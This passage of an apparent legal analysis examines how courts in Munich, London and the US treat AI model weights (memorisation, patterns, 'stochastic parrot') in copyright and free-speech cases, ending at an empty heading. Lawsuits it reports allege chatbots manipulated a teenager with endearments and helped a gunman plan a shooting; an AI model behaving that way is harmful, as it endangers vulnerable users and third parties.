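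Bird & Bird report that the judges likened the model to an MP3, a music file made by lossy compression, and held that a model contains a lyric if it can generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce it. An MP3 stores only numbers from which a player rebuilds something close to the original sound wave, so this answers OpenAI's point that its weights contain no text. The comparison fits less well in other respects. An engineer can say which part of an MP3 holds the second verse, but nobody can locate a verse in GPT-4's weights. An MP3 player also produces the same sound every time, whereas ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts.

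The variation may hardly matter for these nine songs. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage describing the probabilities of the memorised tokens as "often close to 100%". The models' relation to these lyrics was like Model B's relation to the lighthouse poem. But the songs are famous, and their words probably appeared many times in the training data, so the ruling gives no reason to think that GPT-4 contains the lyrics of obscure songs.

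The judges also found that the chatbot's answers were themselves reproductions. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, they held OpenAI, not its users, responsible because the prompts were simple and OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, designed the models and caused the memorisation. A user who asks for a refrain supplies only the song's title. OpenAI would have had a better case for attributing the output to the user if GEMA had needed to paste in half the song to get the other half.

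### Why the mining exception failed

OpenAI's remaining defence was the German version of the EU exception for text and data mining. The judges accepted that the exception generally applies to language models. According to Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, it covers the copies a developer makes while assembling its training data, but not training itself. The reason, according to Mondaq, is that a memorised lyric is not used for any further analysis and simply remains in the finished model as a reproduction. On this point the judges referred to a 2024 Hamburg ruling about LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded pictures to build a dataset for AI training.

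The choice of description mattered more for the mining exception than for the question of reproduction. The judges could treat the mechanism as irrelevant when deciding whether a copy existed, but their reasoning on the exception required the lyrics to still be in the model. If the weights hold patterns, as OpenAI said, training fits the EU definition of mining, which explicitly mentions patterns. But if they hold the words of "Atemlos", then for that song training has produced the work itself rather than information about it.

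The difficulty with this part of the ruling is that a single training run both mines the corpus and memorises songs. The same adjustments to the same weights teach the model grammar and song refrains. A court can treat the lawful and unlawful results separately in its judgment, but a developer has to prevent the unlawful ones in advance, for example by removing duplicates from the training data, and cannot be sure that this has worked.

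### The order and the appeal

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on any infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also upheld GEMA's claims for damages and information, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. A filter could stop ChatGPT from printing the songs, but on the court's reasoning about the weights, a German data centre running the filtered model would still be storing them.

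The appeal is pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The lower court's judges could have referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* calls it surprising that they didn't.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the ruling, arguing that the judges misread how machine learning works and were wrong to treat memorisation as reproduction. Okoń's *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* reports that most scholars in Germany and elsewhere agree with the court that memorisation is reproduction, but a minority, including the German scholars Leistner and Antoine, would keep it outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify a particular work among the parameters. Their reasoning matches OpenAI's argument about definable data. Oddly, it would make a developer's liability depend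 on how well scientists can read weights, so a breakthrough in that research could make a lawful model unlawful.

A critique in Verfassungsblog (2025) considers a work that a model has memorised but outputs only in answer to one long and peculiar prompt. The legal concept of reproduction doesn't depend on how likely the work is to be output, so by the court's reasoning the weights contain it as fully as they contain "Atemlos". Yet its author loses nothing until somebody sees it. Some scholars would therefore treat a memorised work as reproduced only if a user can extract it with reasonable effort. The critique argues that the Munich judges made a similar adjustment without changing the legal test, by stressing that simple prompts had been enough.

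### Washington and Luxembourg

The US Copyright Office had moved towards the same view six months earlier, in the report where it rejected the comparison with human learning. It reasoned that weights are stored in a tangible medium, such as a hard disk, so a work contained in them is fixed there too. Lemley and Cooper point out that the Office cited no case for this. The Office limited the claim by asking, for each work, whether the model had retained substantial protected expression from it. The step from "the weights are fixed" to "the work is fixed" is the weak one. The weights are clearly stable, but a work that appears in one answer out of fifty may not be stable enough "to permit it to be perceived", as the statute requires.

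The Court of Justice may address this view in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU press office's summary, he describes Gemini's language models as complex neural networks that can "understand" and generate natural language after a company has "trained" them by automated processing of large volumes of text. The summary does not mention storage, compression or memory.

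Szpunar's opinion discusses training under a heading which states that using works for that purpose involves acts of reproduction, and it considers "the trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it. The Munich case depends on this distinction. Szpunar advises that the mining exception generally covers training. This part of the opinion favours developers, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) concentrated on the risk to Google from the chatbot's use of news articles. It does not necessarily contradict the Munich ruling, because a court could accept that the exception generally permits training and still find that it does not permit a model to keep a whole song. But OpenAI's lawyers can now cite a senior EU adviser for the general rule, and GEMA has to argue that its case falls outside that rule.

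In Szpunar's view, the questions properly before the Court concern articles that Gemini fetches from the web when a user asks about the news. Answering them doesn't require a theory of what the weights contain, because the model receives the article's text with the prompt. He would ask whether Google got the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall, and whether the answer repeats its wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective steps against it. These tests would give the same result whether the model were a compressed copy of its training data or only a set of statistical patterns.

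The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars that commented on the case, had urged the Court to describe next-token prediction and retrieval accurately. It feared that an ambiguous account of a fast-moving technology could deprive Europe of some of the benefits of AI.

### The quarrel over the word "compression"

The law professor Matthew Sag writes of a "fallacy of compression" in his 2026 article *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*. He accepts that models sometimes memorise works and that this matters to copyright. According to Lemley and Cooper, he objects that "compression" makes lawyers think of MP3 files, when training a model is nothing like making one. Someone who converts a song to an MP3 wants the song back, whereas a developer who trains a model wants a system that can answer questions and usually regards memorised text as wasted capacity.

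According to Lemley and Cooper, Aline Larroyed argues in *The Fallacy of the File* (2025) that "memorisation" is a metaphor and that a model holds nothing resembling a file, so memorisation should have no bearing on copyright. She titled it in reply to Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files Are in the Computer*, whose title comes from the film comedy *Zoolander*. In the film, a male model takes that phrase literally and smashes the computer to get the files out.

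Lemley and Cooper answer that both critics have refuted an analogy but not the technical claim. In the information-theory sense, a model has compressed a memorised text with little loss, whatever image the word "compressed" suggests. A judge who agrees that a model is not a ZIP file still has to explain how it produced the lyrics. Lemley and Cooper compare the word with legal terms such as "fair use" and "transformative", which laypeople regularly misunderstand but lawyers do not propose to drop.

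The article discloses that Lemley has represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. If anything, his past work for them makes this part of the argument more persuasive, since his former clients would rather avoid the idea that weights can contain copies.

Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues raise a subtler objection in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026). They compare extraction to experiments that reconstruct the picture a person is looking at from a scan of their brain. The scan contains information about the picture, but a recognisable image appears only after a separate system reconstructs it. A prompt and a decoding procedure may likewise build the text from traces that are not themselves a copy. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, because the model under study generates the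 words itself, and that a properly designed experiment rules out the prompt as their source.

The reply is convincing for the Munich songs, where the user gave a title and the model produced the lyric. It is less convincing when the prompt contains a long passage from the work and asks the model to continue, because the user has supplied part of what identifies the text. The sensible measure is how much of the work the model produces that was not in the prompt. This measure needs no metaphor, and it would make some claims of memorisation look strong and others trivial.

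A model's output can vary, which raises a problem for courts that JPEGs and MP3s did not. A lossy file produces the same imperfect copy every time. A model's weights are also fixed, but a prompt may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next hundred. Lemley and Cooper say that US law requires actual storage of the work, not just the potential to generate it. If a court saw the model as writing the passage afresh each time, the copy would exist only once someone prompted the model, and the user might be the person who made it. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson suggested something similar in 1986 about works that people generate with computer programs.

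Lemley and Cooper think US courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. This test resembles the "reasonable effort" test that some European scholars favour, and GEMA would probably still have won under it. But the result would depend on the extraction methods known at the time, and researchers keep finding better ones. A model that does not count as containing a copy of a novel today could therefore count as containing one next year, even if its weights have not changed.

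## The view that a model holds only statistical patterns

A London judge dismissed most of a case against Stability AI one week before the Munich court found song lyrics inside OpenAI's models. She accepted that the company's image generator held patterns rather than pictures, which is close to what OpenAI had said about its own models. On this view, the weights record regularities found across billions of examples, such as where adjectives go in an English sentence or how light falls on water. The view's proponents conclude that a model made of these regularities takes nothing from any author, because nobody owns them.

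### How little one example does

The technical part of the argument begins with how training works. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) quoted an account of training that both sides accepted. The program processes the training data in batches, adds up the adjustments calculated from all the pictures in a batch, and takes one step in the combined direction. Adjustments that agree reinforce one another, while conflicting ones largely cancel out. Each picture therefore only partly determines a step, and the program does not use it again until it has gone through the whole dataset, unless the dataset contains duplicates.

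If a training batch contains 2,000 photographs and 300 of them show the sea, all 300 push the weights towards a horizontal line with something darker and rippled below it. One of the 300 also has a gull in the top left corner, which no other photograph in the batch reinforces. After training on billions of pictures, the weights encode a good deal about seas and almost nothing about that gull.

The size of the finished model also supports this view. Professor Brox, an expert witness whose evidence on this point Getty Images did not challenge, compared the weights of Stable Diffusion with one of the datasets used to train it, LAION-5B. The dataset takes up about 220 terabytes and the weights 3.44 gigabytes. He called this a difference of around five orders of magnitude, and the ratio is about 64,000 to one. The dataset lists more than five billion pictures, so there is less than one byte of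 weights for each picture, and one byte can store a single letter.

### What copyright leaves free

The legal part of this view predates generative AI. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy the listings from another company's telephone directory, because names, towns and numbers are facts and putting them in alphabetical order takes no creativity. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York held that Google could scan millions of books without permission to build a search tool, which also let researchers count how often words appeared across the collection. Sag, who has written about such cases since 2009, calls this "non-expressive use", meaning that a machine copies the works but nobody receives the authors' expression.

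If training keeps only what many works have in common, then training on a novel is roughly like a linguist counting its words, and the working copies serve a lawful purpose. Judge Alsup used similar language in *Bartz*, writing in a passage quoted by the law firm Finnegan that Anthropic had used the books to "iteratively map statistical relationships" between fragments of text. The next month, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that a model identifies "statistical relationships among words".

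The Google decision helps AI companies defend the purpose of their copying, but not their claims about what the weights contain. Google acknowledged that it kept complete scans of the books on its servers. It won because of how it used the scans and how little of the text it showed the public. *Bartz* confirmed that, in American law, a company can lose the argument that its model holds only patterns and still have a good fair use defence. English law has no such defence, so the description of the model mattered far more in London.

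### *Getty Images v. Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in 2023 for scraping millions of its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Shortly before closing submissions at the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped most of its copyright case. It had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures. One of the two main claims that remained was about trade marks, because some generated pictures carried versions of Getty's watermark. The other was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an infringing copy.

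Under the 1988 Act, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Both sides agreed that making the weights had involved copying Getty's photographs onto servers. Getty argued that a model trained abroad and downloaded in Britain was therefore an infringing copy, whatever it contained. It did not claim that Stable Diffusion was a copy of any photograph or stored one, or that training had favoured any particular photograph. Smith therefore had no dispute to settle about what the weights held.

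Stability argued that an "article" has to be a physical thing. Smith rejected this because the Act covers storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she saw no reason why Parliament would have wanted to exclude cloud storage, which did not exist in 1988. Stability won on its second argument, that an infringing copy has to be a copy.

Getty's best precedent was *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about memory chips that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second. The judge in that case had said that an article becomes infringing because of the way it is made and need not remain a copy afterwards. Getty took this to mean that what matters is how the article is made. Smith reasoned that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a photograph. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

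Getty's counsel warned that companies could now do their copying abroad and import the results. Smith replied that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have meant the Act to cover it. This repeats her conclusion without addressing counsel's concern.

In case she was wrong on the law, she also made findings of fact, nearly all in Getty's favour. She found that downloading a model counts as importing it, that people in the UK had downloaded Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions, and that Stability knew its training data included pictures with Getty's watermark. The exception was Stability's online service, which would not have infringed in any event because its servers were abroad and no copy of the model reached the user. The claim over the downloads failed because the weights had never contained a copy of Getty's pictures.

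### What "patterns" covered in the Getty evidence

The experts also agreed, though the judge did not need this, that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures nearly identical to ones in its training data, and they called these memorised. According to the parties' agreed technical primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some of them to "memorize individual patterns". A pattern in that phrase can be a single photograph, so a model could hold only patterns, in the experts' sense, and still hold somebody's picture.

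Smith dealt with this by noting that nobody had produced evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works. That was right on the case before her. But her statement that the model has never stored those works depends on what Getty chose to argue, and no one had searched the weights for them. The file-size calculation shows only that Stable Diffusion cannot contain the whole collection. A 3.44-gigabyte file could hold more than 30,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each, if it held nothing else.

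Getty's watermark is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that patterns belong to no one. Getty puts it on every one of the hundreds of millions of pictures on its websites. Training reinforced the watermark and the line of the horizon for the same reason, because both appeared in a great many examples. The model reproduced the watermark well enough for Getty to win part of its trade mark claim. A pattern that recurs across many examples can be a particular thing that someone owns. A song posted on thousands of websites becomes a pattern in the same way, and the primer itself named duplicated training data as the presumed main cause of memorisation.

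Stability's staff had noticed something similar. In a February 2023 email, which Smith quoted when she considered what the company knew, an employee wrote that none of the models then in development could be released, partly because they replicated logos and copyrighted artworks.

Counsel, usually Stability's, offered Smith various analogies for the model, and she set them all aside as controversial and of no real assistance. She kept the word "patterns" because it came from the experts. But in the sentence that decided the claim, she described the weights as having "learnt" things, which is also an analogy.

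The judge's reasoning leaves room for later claims. She held that an infringing copy can be intangible and that a download is an import. A photographer who could prove that a downloadable model had memorised one of their pictures would have the element that Getty's claim lacked.

### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*. She refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark finding. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that she also had the order state that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claim and that the court had not decided it. That wording should stop people from citing the case as a ruling that training is lawful.

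Getty took the question to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. Pinsent Masons expected the appeal to leave some of the UK's AI copyright questions open whatever the result. The judges have to decide whether an infringing copy must contain the work at some point. If not, the description of the weights would no longer matter for this kind of claim, because a model trained abroad on unlicensed photographs could be an infringing copy in Britain even if it retained nothing from them. If so, claimants will have to prove what is in the weights.

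In *ANI v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a news agency, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. The court had to distinguish what a model retains in its weights from what it looks up on web pages. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the result a narrow escape for OpenAI.

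### *Concord v. Anthropic*

Getty's lawyers conceded that the model stored none of Getty's pictures, but the music publishers suing Anthropic in California have made no such concession. In a complaint first filed in 2023, they allege that Claude reproduced song lyrics. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they ask Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic copied 499 works both in training and in Claude's output, and that neither kind of copying was fair use.

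In its filings, Anthropic describes what training extracts as "statistical correlations". Its motion calls the use of lyrics "transformative", and PYMNTS, relying on Reuters, quotes the company as saying the material served to "help Claude understand human language and enable progress and productivity in science". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, and a group of copyright law professors each filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

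"Statistical correlations" accurately describes what training adjusts, and it is relevant to the question of purpose, since Anthropic plainly did not train Claude to run a lyrics website. But the phrase does not show that the lyrics are absent from the weights, because correlations can be strong enough to reproduce a text. Model B's near-certain predictions about the lighthouse poem are also correlations, and in sequence they produce the whole poem, so the poem is in its weights. Any lyrics that Claude can print from a title alone are in its weights in the same way.

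The publishers also need to avoid claiming too much. If Claude prints a lyric, that is evidence about that lyric but little evidence about the other 498 works. The claim that Anthropic copied all 499 works in training is easier to support, because it concerns the files Anthropic used and doesn't depend on a view about the weights. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, the court had scheduled a hearing on the competing motions for 21 October 2026.

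### *In re OpenAI*

The largest American dispute combines suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Both sides in the authors' cases asked for summary judgment in early September 2026. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs "regurgitated" content from the plaintiffs' books. The regurgitated text typically ran to a few dozen words. MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the passage.

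The figure works out at seven conversations in ten million. It is good evidence about market harm, because readers who never see the text cannot use it in place of the book. It is much weaker evidence about what the model has memorised in its weights, because most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, spreadsheets and homework, and the rate would be tiny even if a model could recite every one of these novels. Extraction tests on the books would be better evidence of that.

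OpenAI's brief in the newspapers' cases, which cover 10.8 million articles, uses the argument about unprotected facts more directly. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* lists some items that OpenAI says have only thin protection: sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and snow totals for Colorado. These examples strongly favor the view that a model takes only information, because they contain little else. They are a poor guide to feature articles or restaurant reviews, where much of the value is in the writing. OpenAI also points out that the plaintiffs' experts in the Google case extracted 16 percent of the text of books and that Google still won. That comparison doesn't depend on whether a model holds only patterns, since Google had the whole text.

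The plaintiff authors have mostly avoided the question of what the weights contain. The Authors Guild (2026) summarises their motion as asking the court to find that the two companies infringed by pirating books, copying them for training and trading them with each other as a kind of currency. Each of these acts involved ordinary files, so the plaintiffs can prove them without an expert on neural networks.

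The Department of Justice sided with the companies in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), three days before OpenAI filed. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs. Training a language model on copyrighted text would then not infringe unless a distinct use replaced the protected expression. Sag says the department never uses the term "non-expressive use" but makes exactly that argument, and he welcomes its rejection of Judge Chhabria's theory of market dilution.

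The government's division into training and outputs leaves out the weights, which training produces and the model uses to generate outputs. This omission doesn't matter if the weights hold only general patterns. But if they hold a novel, the supposedly temporary copying has left a lasting result in weights that the developer runs for years and may release for anyone to download. The division therefore works best if the description of weights as patterns is true.

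### Judges who ask a model what words mean

Judges have also relied on the same description to give a model's answers some authority. American courts often read a statute or contract by the ordinary meaning of its words, and usually consult dictionaries to find it. In *Snell v. United Specialty* (2024), the federal appeal court in Atlanta heard a dispute over whether installing a trampoline level with the ground was "landscaping", and so whether the installer's insurer had to defend him after a child was hurt on it. The court decided the case for another reason. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result, but wrote separately to say that he had asked ChatGPT the question, that it had answered yes, and that he thought judges should consider using such tools.

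Newsom reasoned that language models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on an enormous range of writing, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. AI companies cite the same breadth as evidence that a model takes very little from any one writer, whereas Newsom cited it as evidence that a model reflects nearly everyone. He warned that models can invent answers and underrepresent people who write little online, and that lawyers might try several models until one agreed with them. He wanted models used alongside dictionaries, not in place of them.

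Newsom went further in *United States v. Deleon*, later the same year. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him, and the robber's sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define the two words but not the phrase, so Newsom asked three chatbots for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and wording but shared a core meaning of limiting someone's movement by physical force, a device or some other physical means. He found the small differences reassuring, because people also vary when asked what a phrase means.

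The comparison with people is the weakest part of this argument. The thirty answers came from three sets of weights rather than thirty speakers, and asking a chatbot again samples the same probabilities. Those probabilities would work as a survey only if they matched the share of speakers who use the phrase each way, which assumes that training does something like averaging over speakers. Companies also train their chatbots further to be helpful and cautious, so an answer about "restrained" partly reflects how a developer wanted its product to sound.

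The linguists Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider and their colleagues make this last point at length and warn lawyers against treating a commercial chatbot as a neutral instrument. Thomas Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and the linguist Jesse Egbert object that a chatbot gives its conclusion without the evidence. They prefer to search large collections of real text, where anyone can read the examples and disagree about them. The law professor Jonathan Choi tested models on questions of legal interpretation and found that small changes in a question's wording could change the answers substantially. Newsom's repeated prompts would not have revealed this because he kept the wording the same.

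In 2025 the District of Columbia's highest local court overturned a woman's cruelty conviction for leaving her dog in a parked car on a hot day, because it found too little evidence that this particular dog had suffered. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a hot car would harm it and cited its clear yes as a check on what is common knowledge. The view that a model holds only statistical patterns supports this use better than it supports using a model to define a word. Warnings about dogs in hot cars are so frequent online that training would strongly reinforce them, so the answer is fair evidence of what people commonly believe.

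## The view that a model is a stochastic parrot

The "stochastic parrot" view goes a step further than the statistical description. It holds that the patterns in a model's weights are only patterns in the form of words, so there is no meaning behind the text the model produces. Copyright lawyers rarely need this claim, since a passage can infringe whether or not the model understood it. The claim matters more when somebody sues over what a chatbot told them or told others about them, and when legislators ask whether a machine could ever count as a person.

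### What the 2021 paper claimed

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Bender is a linguist, and Gebru had co-led Google's research team on the ethics of AI. The paper uses "language model" to mean any system trained to predict strings of text. Its best-known sentence describes such a system as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how those forms combine but "without any reference to meaning".

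"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" lists twelve language models from 2019 to 2021, starting with Google's BERT (340 million weights) and ending with Switch-C (about 1.6 trillion). The list includes GPT-3 but not ChatGPT, which came out more than a year later.

Their argument starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as sounds or letters, with meanings, and that the training data contains only the forms. People make sense of words by picturing whoever wrote them and what that person wanted to convey. They do this automatically even with machine text, which nobody wrote to convey anything, so the reader supplies the meaning. Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, had illustrated the point a year earlier with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders. It learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders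 itself. It can manage small talk, but when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" warned about harms including energy use, prejudice in training data and text that extremists could use for recruitment. It cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. It warned especially that synthetic text can enter a conversation "without any person or entity being accountable for it". A footnote proposed distinguishing real communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output by asking whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. The law can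 make at least the organisation accountable.

The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, where managers had objected to it. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. Google dismissed the paper's fourth author, Margaret Mitchell, who had signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", soon afterwards. After ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joked that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related word of the year for 2023.

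### The case as its holders make it now

In July 2026 the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli described a language model as "a parrot with a penchant for probability" in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* Bender now prefers "synthetic text extruding machine", a phrase she uses in a 2025 book with the sociologist Alex Hanna. The popular version is "autocomplete", the idea that a chatbot suggests the next word as a phone keyboard does, but with far more data and computing power.

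The strongest part of the case holds even if current models aren't bad at anything. A model produces true and false sentences by the same process, and the reader can't tell them apart from the wording. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get one real case and one invented case, cited with equal confidence. A human expert who invents cases can lose a job or a licence, but a model has no job or licence to lose. Bender and colleagues also anticipated the reply that models do well on tests of understanding. They asked whether anyone has learned how to build a machine that understands from a model that can "cheat its way through tests" by manipulating form.

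In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) think the parrot metaphor fitted early models but no longer fits. Developers now also reward models for answers that a program can check, and the models write out intermediate steps in which they can find and correct their own errors. Unlike a parrot, these systems gain information from what they have just written. Recent experiments, such as those by Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, also count against the strong claim that a model never gets beyond surface statistics. "Autocomplete" accurately describes how the text comes out, one token at a time, but it doesn't describe how the weights arrive at the probabilities, which is where any understanding would have to be.

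If a legal rule depended on understanding, judges would have to settle this argument, and settle it again for each new generation of models.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Very few court documents use the phrase "stochastic parrot". The most prominent is the 21 May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In that order, the phrase appears only in the title of the 2021 paper.

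Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional people, celebrities and therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had developed the language model LaMDA. The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, and at that stage a judge must take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

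According to Garcia's complaint, Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and had quoted Bender and colleagues to explain why. Conway used this allegation to describe the alleged defect, that the characters seemed so human that Sewell read too much into words for which they had no accountability. She also used it to support an inference that Google knew the product was dangerous. The paper therefore served as evidence of how people read and what Google's staff had been thinking, and neither point required a finding that the model is a parrot.

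The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot produces. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. However, she wrote that the defendants had failed to "articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but in her view they did not explain how the two were alike.

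Conway took her test from a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media. Barrett contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's decision to exclude a message with an AI tool whose owner tells it to remove "hateful" posts, and asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all in the second example. Conway thought Character.AI was more like the second example, and at that early stage of the lawsuit she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's words as speech. She let the product liability claims go ahead insofar as they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

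Conway held only that the defendants had not yet persuaded her, but Garcia's side read more into this. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers helped to bring the case, announced that the outputs "were nothing more than words strung together by probabilistic determinations" and were not protected. That is close to the parrot view. A law clinic had argued similarly, in a brief for three youth organisations, that text generated by statistical methods lacks human intent and expressive purpose, according to Grigic in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*.

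Her critics thought even this went too far. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), objected that the order "presumes non-expressiveness". The law professor Eric Goldman, in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), called it plainly wrong to doubt that strung-together words are speech. He wrote that the real question is whose speech they are, and noticed that the defendants had avoided answering it. He suggested they did so because a company that claims a chatbot's words as its own gives up an argument it may want in a defamation case.

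No higher court reviewed the ruling. Two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, supported an immediate appeal, arguing that the uncertainty could stifle the industry. Conway refused permission in July 2025 (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). In January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The court papers did not disclose the terms.

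Other suits have taken up the question. California courts have grouped about a dozen wrongful-death and product liability cases against OpenAI. In Florida, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The next month, the widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

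### Whether speech needs a speaker who understands

The parrot argument in its shortest form, from Navaroli's column, is that a model's output is "not grounded in communicative intent", in the words of the 2021 paper, and is "therefore not speech at all". The premise is about linguistics, but the conclusion is a claim about constitutional law that has little support in existing doctrine.

Courts ask whether a person intended to convey a message when the person acted rather than spoke, for instance by burning a flag. Conway accepted the defendants' point that this requirement belongs to the test for conduct, although she still thought speech must be expressive in some way. Barrett asked whether a human being had made a choice, which also doesn't depend on whether the model understands. A model that understood every word it produced would still not be a human being with constitutional rights,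 so proving that their models are not parrots would not help the companies on this point.

Conway wrote in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" protected by the Bill of Rights. She cited a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had objected to paying for a business licence to exhibit him. The appeal court declined to consider the cat's own right to free speech.

The main counter-argument is based on the rights of listeners. *The Listener's First Amendment* (Dobson Santiago, 2026) points out that the cat's case did not settle whether people who wanted to hear Blackie had a right to do so. The Supreme Court has recognised listeners' rights for decades. In 1965 it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver foreign communist propaganda. Justice Brennan wrote in a separate opinion that the addressees could rely on their own rights, whether or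 not the foreign governments that sent the propaganda had any. In 1976 the Court struck down a ban on advertising prescription drug prices, largely because customers had an interest in knowing them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made a similar case for AI output in 2023.

On this approach, a judge asks whether the words carried meaning for the person who read them. Bender and colleagues' theory of reading explains how they could, because it holds that readers supply the meaning. Their paper treats that meaning as an illusion, but a patient who learns from a chatbot that two of her medicines are dangerous together has learned something true and useful, whatever happened inside the model.

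The EFF, the digital rights group that supported Anthropic in the lyrics case, also argues that chatbot output is protected, but for a different reason. It says that describing a chatbot as "a thinking, speaking robot" gives the technology too much credit, and it points instead to the expressive choices of the people who build and use it. It warns that without this protection, a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. Someone can therefore hold something close to the parrot view and still think that the First Amendment covers chatbot output.

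It is hard to say where the listener argument should stop. If every rule about a chatbot's words had to survive strict constitutional review, most injury claims would fail. Dobson Santiago would leave a product's functional design outside the First Amendment and apply ordinary free-speech rules to claims about its content, which can still succeed. A lawnmower's missing blade guard is a design defect that has nothing to do with speech. But if a company builds a chatbot to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative endearments, the defect is what the chatbot says. Goldman therefore thinks the line between design and content is illusory. He is also uneasy about celebrating a right to receive words when the listener was allegedly addicted to them and came to harm.

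### *Walters v. OpenAI*

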